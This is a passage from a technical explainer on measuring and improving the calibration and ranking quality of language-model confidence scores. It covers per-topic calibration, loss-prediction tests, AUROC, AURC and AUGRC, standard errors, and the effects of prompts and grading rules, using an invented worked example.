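A pooled AUROC close to the within-topic figures doesn't rule out a shift between topics, because the shift may lower the pooled AUROC by as much as differences in topic difficulty raise it. The change in pooled AUROC after fitting a separate calibration map for each topic is the safer test.

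The team is still one point short of its target, so it draws a second answer to each question and records whether the two match. Suppose they match half the time in every row of the table, and that matching answers are right 10 percentage points more often than the row's average and non-matching answers 10 points less often. A predictor that uses the stated confidence, the topic and whether the answers match then reaches 78.0%.

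| Score | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Accuracy, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.349 | 0.357 | 0.598 | 66.9% |
| One map for all answers | 0 | 0.232 | 0.598 | 66.9% |
| One map per topic | 0 | 0.201 | 0.722 | 74.0% |
| Predictor that also sees the match | 0 | 0.191 | 0.754 | 78.0% |

This team can stop here, since it has met its target without any training. A team that needed 85% would have to go on.

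### The loss-prediction test

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) provides a theory for the comparison with a small predictor. It studies when a second model can forecast a predictor's loss better than the predictor's own probabilities do. Under squared loss, a predictor that outputs a probability $p$ implies a forecast of $p(1-p)$ for its own loss, which is the average loss if $p$ is accurate. The second model's advantage is how much lower its forecast's squared error is than that of $p(1-p)$.

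Rabanser and Papernot apply the test to a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A confidence score $s$ then implies an expected loss of $1 - s$. If the second model gives the answer a probability $f$ of being right, and $y$ is the outcome, the advantage is

$$Adv = \mathbb{E}[(y - s)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(y - f)^2]$$

The predictor's advantage is the difference between two Brier scores. In the invented example, its advantage over the stated confidence is 0.166, but 0.125 of that arises only because the stated confidence is on the wrong scale. The fair baseline is the recalibrated confidence, and the predictor's advantage over that is 0.041. Of this, 0.031 comes from knowing the topic and 0.010 from the match between answers.

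Gollakota and colleagues connect the advantage to multicalibration, meaning calibration within many groups of inputs. For a weight $c$ between −1 and 1 that may depend on anything known about the question, a multicalibrated score has $\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-s)]$ close to zero. To see the connection, write $\delta = f - s$ for the change that the second model makes to the score. Expanding the squares gives

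$$Adv = 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,(y-s)] - \mathbb{E}[\delta^2] \le 2\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\,(y-s)]$$

If the advantage is $\alpha$, then $\mathbb{E}[\delta(y-s)]$ is at least $\alpha/2$, so the second model's $\delta$ is a weight for which the score is miscalibrated. Conversely, if some weight $c$ has $\mathbb{E}[c\,(y-s)] = \beta > 0$, then adding $\beta c$ to the score lowers its Brier score by at least $\beta^2$. In the example, let $c$ be 1 for history and −1 for law. After the single map, $\beta$ is 0.165, so adding 0.165 to every history score and subtracting it from every law score lowers the Brier score by 0.027. The separate maps lower it slightly more, by 0.031, because they also adjust each confidence level.

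The meaning of the second model's advantage depends on its inputs. If its only input is the score, an advantage shows ordinary miscalibration, which a single map can repair. If the advantage appears only when the question or topic is added, the score is miscalibrated between groups. If it appears only when the hidden states are added, the language model has information that its score doesn't reflect.

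The original squared-loss version of the test can't detect miscalibration at a confidence of 0.5, where the squared loss is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong. The loss forecast can't be improved there, even if 90% of the answers are right. A team should therefore train its predictor on whether answers are right, not on their squared loss.

Gollakota and colleagues checked the theory on two datasets of bank customers, with six kinds of predictor and four kinds of second model. The second model's advantage grew with the largest calibration error in any of 13 to 15 customer groups. It was negligible for the kinds of predictor that were well calibrated from the start. These were small tabular problems with known groups, so they provide little evidence about how much graded data the test needs on a language model's hidden states.

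In the image experiments by Rabanser and Papernot, the second model was a small network that read the 512 numbers in a ResNet-18 classifier's last hidden layer. They trained it on a fifth of the training images, which they had held out when training the classifier. A classifier makes few mistakes on images it was trained on, so those images would give the second network little to learn from.

When the second network can't beat the classifier's confidence, that rules out only improvements the network could have learned from its inputs. They conclude that the ranking is then effectively optimal, which is too strong. Their proof uses a weight that marks the wrongly ranked answers, and it assumes that the second network can express this weight because it lies between −1 and 1. But any given network can't express many of the weights in that range. In the invented example, a predictor that sees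 only the stated confidence does no better than the recalibrated score, yet using the topic as well raises accuracy in the most confident half by seven points.

An advantage doesn't guarantee a higher AUROC either, because a predictor may sharpen some probabilities while reordering few answers. The team should check both the advantage and the AUROC on the test half.

### When no predictor does better

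A predictor may fail because the team has too few graded answers to fit it. A simple way to check is to double the fitting data and see whether the test Brier score still improves.

If the predictor isn't improving, the team can give it information the model didn't have. Gollakota and colleagues use the example of a hospital that receives a model for reading X-rays and also has the patients' medical histories. For a language model, the extra information could be retrieved documents or a stronger model's opinion. If it predicts the mistakes, the model lacks the knowledge to recognize them. The team can then supply the information at run time or train the model on graded answers. The most direct test of whether training would help is a short trial of the kind of fine-tuning that Xie and colleagues used.

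If outside information doesn't help, the grades may be the problem. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, a score separates its right and wrong answers perfectly, and the graders get a random 10% of the grades wrong. The measured AUROC would be only 0.894. Having several people grade the same answers shows how much they disagree, and Rabanser and Papernot recommend this for estimating the errors that no method can remove. Because of those errors, the team has to lower its target or review more answers by hand.

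### Comparing models that give different answers

Measuring what tuning did to a model is harder than diagnosing the tuned model alone, because the model makes different mistakes before and after tuning. This can change AUROC a lot even if the confidences stay the same. In the ten answers from the first section, suppose training corrects the mistake at 0.70 and leaves every confidence unchanged. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but AUROC falls from 0.708 to 0.524 because the lowest confidence now belongs to a right answer instead of a mistake. If training instead makes the right answer at 0.75 wrong, accuracy falls to 50% and AUROC rises to 0.84.

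Ding and colleagues produced the same effect with an image classifier tested on 10,000 photographs. They counted its 300 least certain correct predictions as wrong. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, while AUROC rose from 0.937 to 0.981. AURC got 38% worse, as it should, so they recommend it for comparing different models. They also prove that if two models have the same accuracy, one ROC curve lies above the other everywhere exactly when its risk-coverage curve is better everywhere. If the curves cross, AUROC and AURC can still rank the models differently.

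E-AURC only partly removes the influence of accuracy. Galil and colleagues compare two models whose confidence carries no information, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. The model with 20% accuracy has an E-AURC of 0.318, and the model with 80% accuracy has 0.178. A worse model can also get a better E-AURC. In the ten-answer example, making the correct answer with 0.75 confidence wrong improves E-AURC from 0.138 to 0.095.

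AURC has its own bias, toward errors at the top of the ranking. Among ten answers, an error in first place adds 0.293 to AURC and one in fifth place adds 0.085, about 3.5 times less. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all the answers instead of by the accepted ones. The area under the new curve, AUGRC, is the probability that, of two randomly drawn answers, the first is wrong and has the higher confidence. With accuracy $a$ this works out as

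$$AUGRC = a(1-a)(1 - AUROC) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

A lower AUGRC is better. Under AUGRC, an error in first place counts only about 1.7 times as much as one in fifth place. Making the answer at 0.75 wrong raises AUGRC from 0.150 to 0.165, as it should. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed their ranking on five of them.

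AUGRC suits a team choosing between two complete systems, but it can't show whether tuning damaged the ranking because it combines accuracy with ranking. To check for that damage, the team can collect answers from both the base and tuned models, have each model score both sets, and compare the two AUROCs within each set. Tao and colleagues measured each version of Qwen3 on its own answers, so part of the improvement they attribute to post-training may come from differences in the answers rather than in the confidence scores.

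A smaller problem with fixed answers is that a model tends to give a lower probability to text it would not have written. Kim and Kang had the same model answer each question under two prompts, then scored both answers under one of those prompts. The answer written under that prompt got a token probability 0.187 higher on average. An answer from another model could similarly get a lower probability because of its wording alone, so both sets are worth scoring.

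Ties can also distort the comparison. In the invented example, 32% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer have equal stated confidence, so breaking those ties could move the AUROC of 0.598 by at most 0.161 in either direction. A team should report the share of tied pairs and check how its software orders them for accuracy-coverage curves. If tied answers stay in file order and the file lists right answers first, the curve will overstate how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

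### How many graded answers are enough

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published the usual approximation for the standard error of an AUROC in 1982. For an AUROC of $A$ measured on $n_+$ right and $n_-$ wrong answers, it is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_+ - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_- - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_+ n_-}}$$

with $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses the whole ROC curve, on forty tests of drug-docking software. The two agreed closely. The largest disagreements came from tests with only eight and sixteen positive cases.

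Suppose a model solves 10 of 30 contest problems and its confidence has an AUROC of 0.6. The standard error is 0.113, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 to 0.82. The model's confidence could tend to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones, or it could separate them fairly well. For this reason, the results on 30-problem benchmarks in the experiments by Li and colleagues are mostly inconclusive. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, the standard error at the same AUROC would be 0.025.

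The number of right or wrong answers, whichever is smaller, limits the precision of an AUROC estimate. With an AUROC of 0.8 on 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.014 if half of them are wrong and 0.038 if only 20 are. An accurate model makes few errors, so it needs a harder test or a much larger one. Small counts also limit estimates within a topic. With 50 history answers instead of 1,000, the standard error in the invented example would be about 0.08, more than the difference between the within-topic and pooled figures.

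Using the same answers for two scores also makes the comparison more precise. *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* gives the variance of the difference between two AUROCs as the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, the difference has a standard error of 0.071 when they come from separate sets of answers, and 0.032 when they come from the same answers and their errors have a correlation of 0.8.

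The formula assumes continuous scores, so a paired bootstrap is safer when many scores are tied. The team draws a new sample of questions from the test set with replacement, recomputes both AUROCs and records the difference. Repeating this a thousand times gives an interval for the difference.

### The prompt and the grading rule

Kim and Kang used such intervals to measure how much a comparison depends on its setup. Across their 20 combinations of model and dataset, switching from a bare question to the prompt that had produced the answer changed the AUROC gap between stated confidence and token probability by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap itself, which had been 0.145. In eight combinations, the switch reversed which score was better, and the intervals excluded zero under both prompts.

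Asking only for a short guess, without a confidence, produced about four fifths of the rise in the token probability's average AUROC. Moving the label "Answer:" into the model's turn lowered the average slightly. Reporting only whether the prompt asked for a confidence is therefore not enough. The effect was weaker in base models, where the interval excluded zero in 12 combinations instead of 17. Comparing the two models' scores after a bare question could therefore make tuning look more harmful to the ranking than it is.

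After the bare question, the grading rule affected calibration more than ranking. Kim and Kang switched from accepting an answer that contains the reference answer, or is contained in it, to requiring an exact match. This changed the ECE gap by 0.181 after the bare question and by 0.005 after the full prompt. The AUROC gap changed by about 0.03 in both cases.

Stated confidence also depends on how an answer is worded. On TriviaQA, the models gave one accepted form of a right answer 0.114 more confidence than another. When Kim and Kang supplied the right answer and another model's wrong answer to the same question, the right one got more confidence in only 32% of pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. Counting ties as half gives 0.55, close to chance. Before using a model's stated confidence to check answers from elsewhere, a team should test it on such answers, because its AUROC may be much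 higher on the model's own answers.

Kim and Kang also found that calibration maps fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to another, even though the answers were the same.
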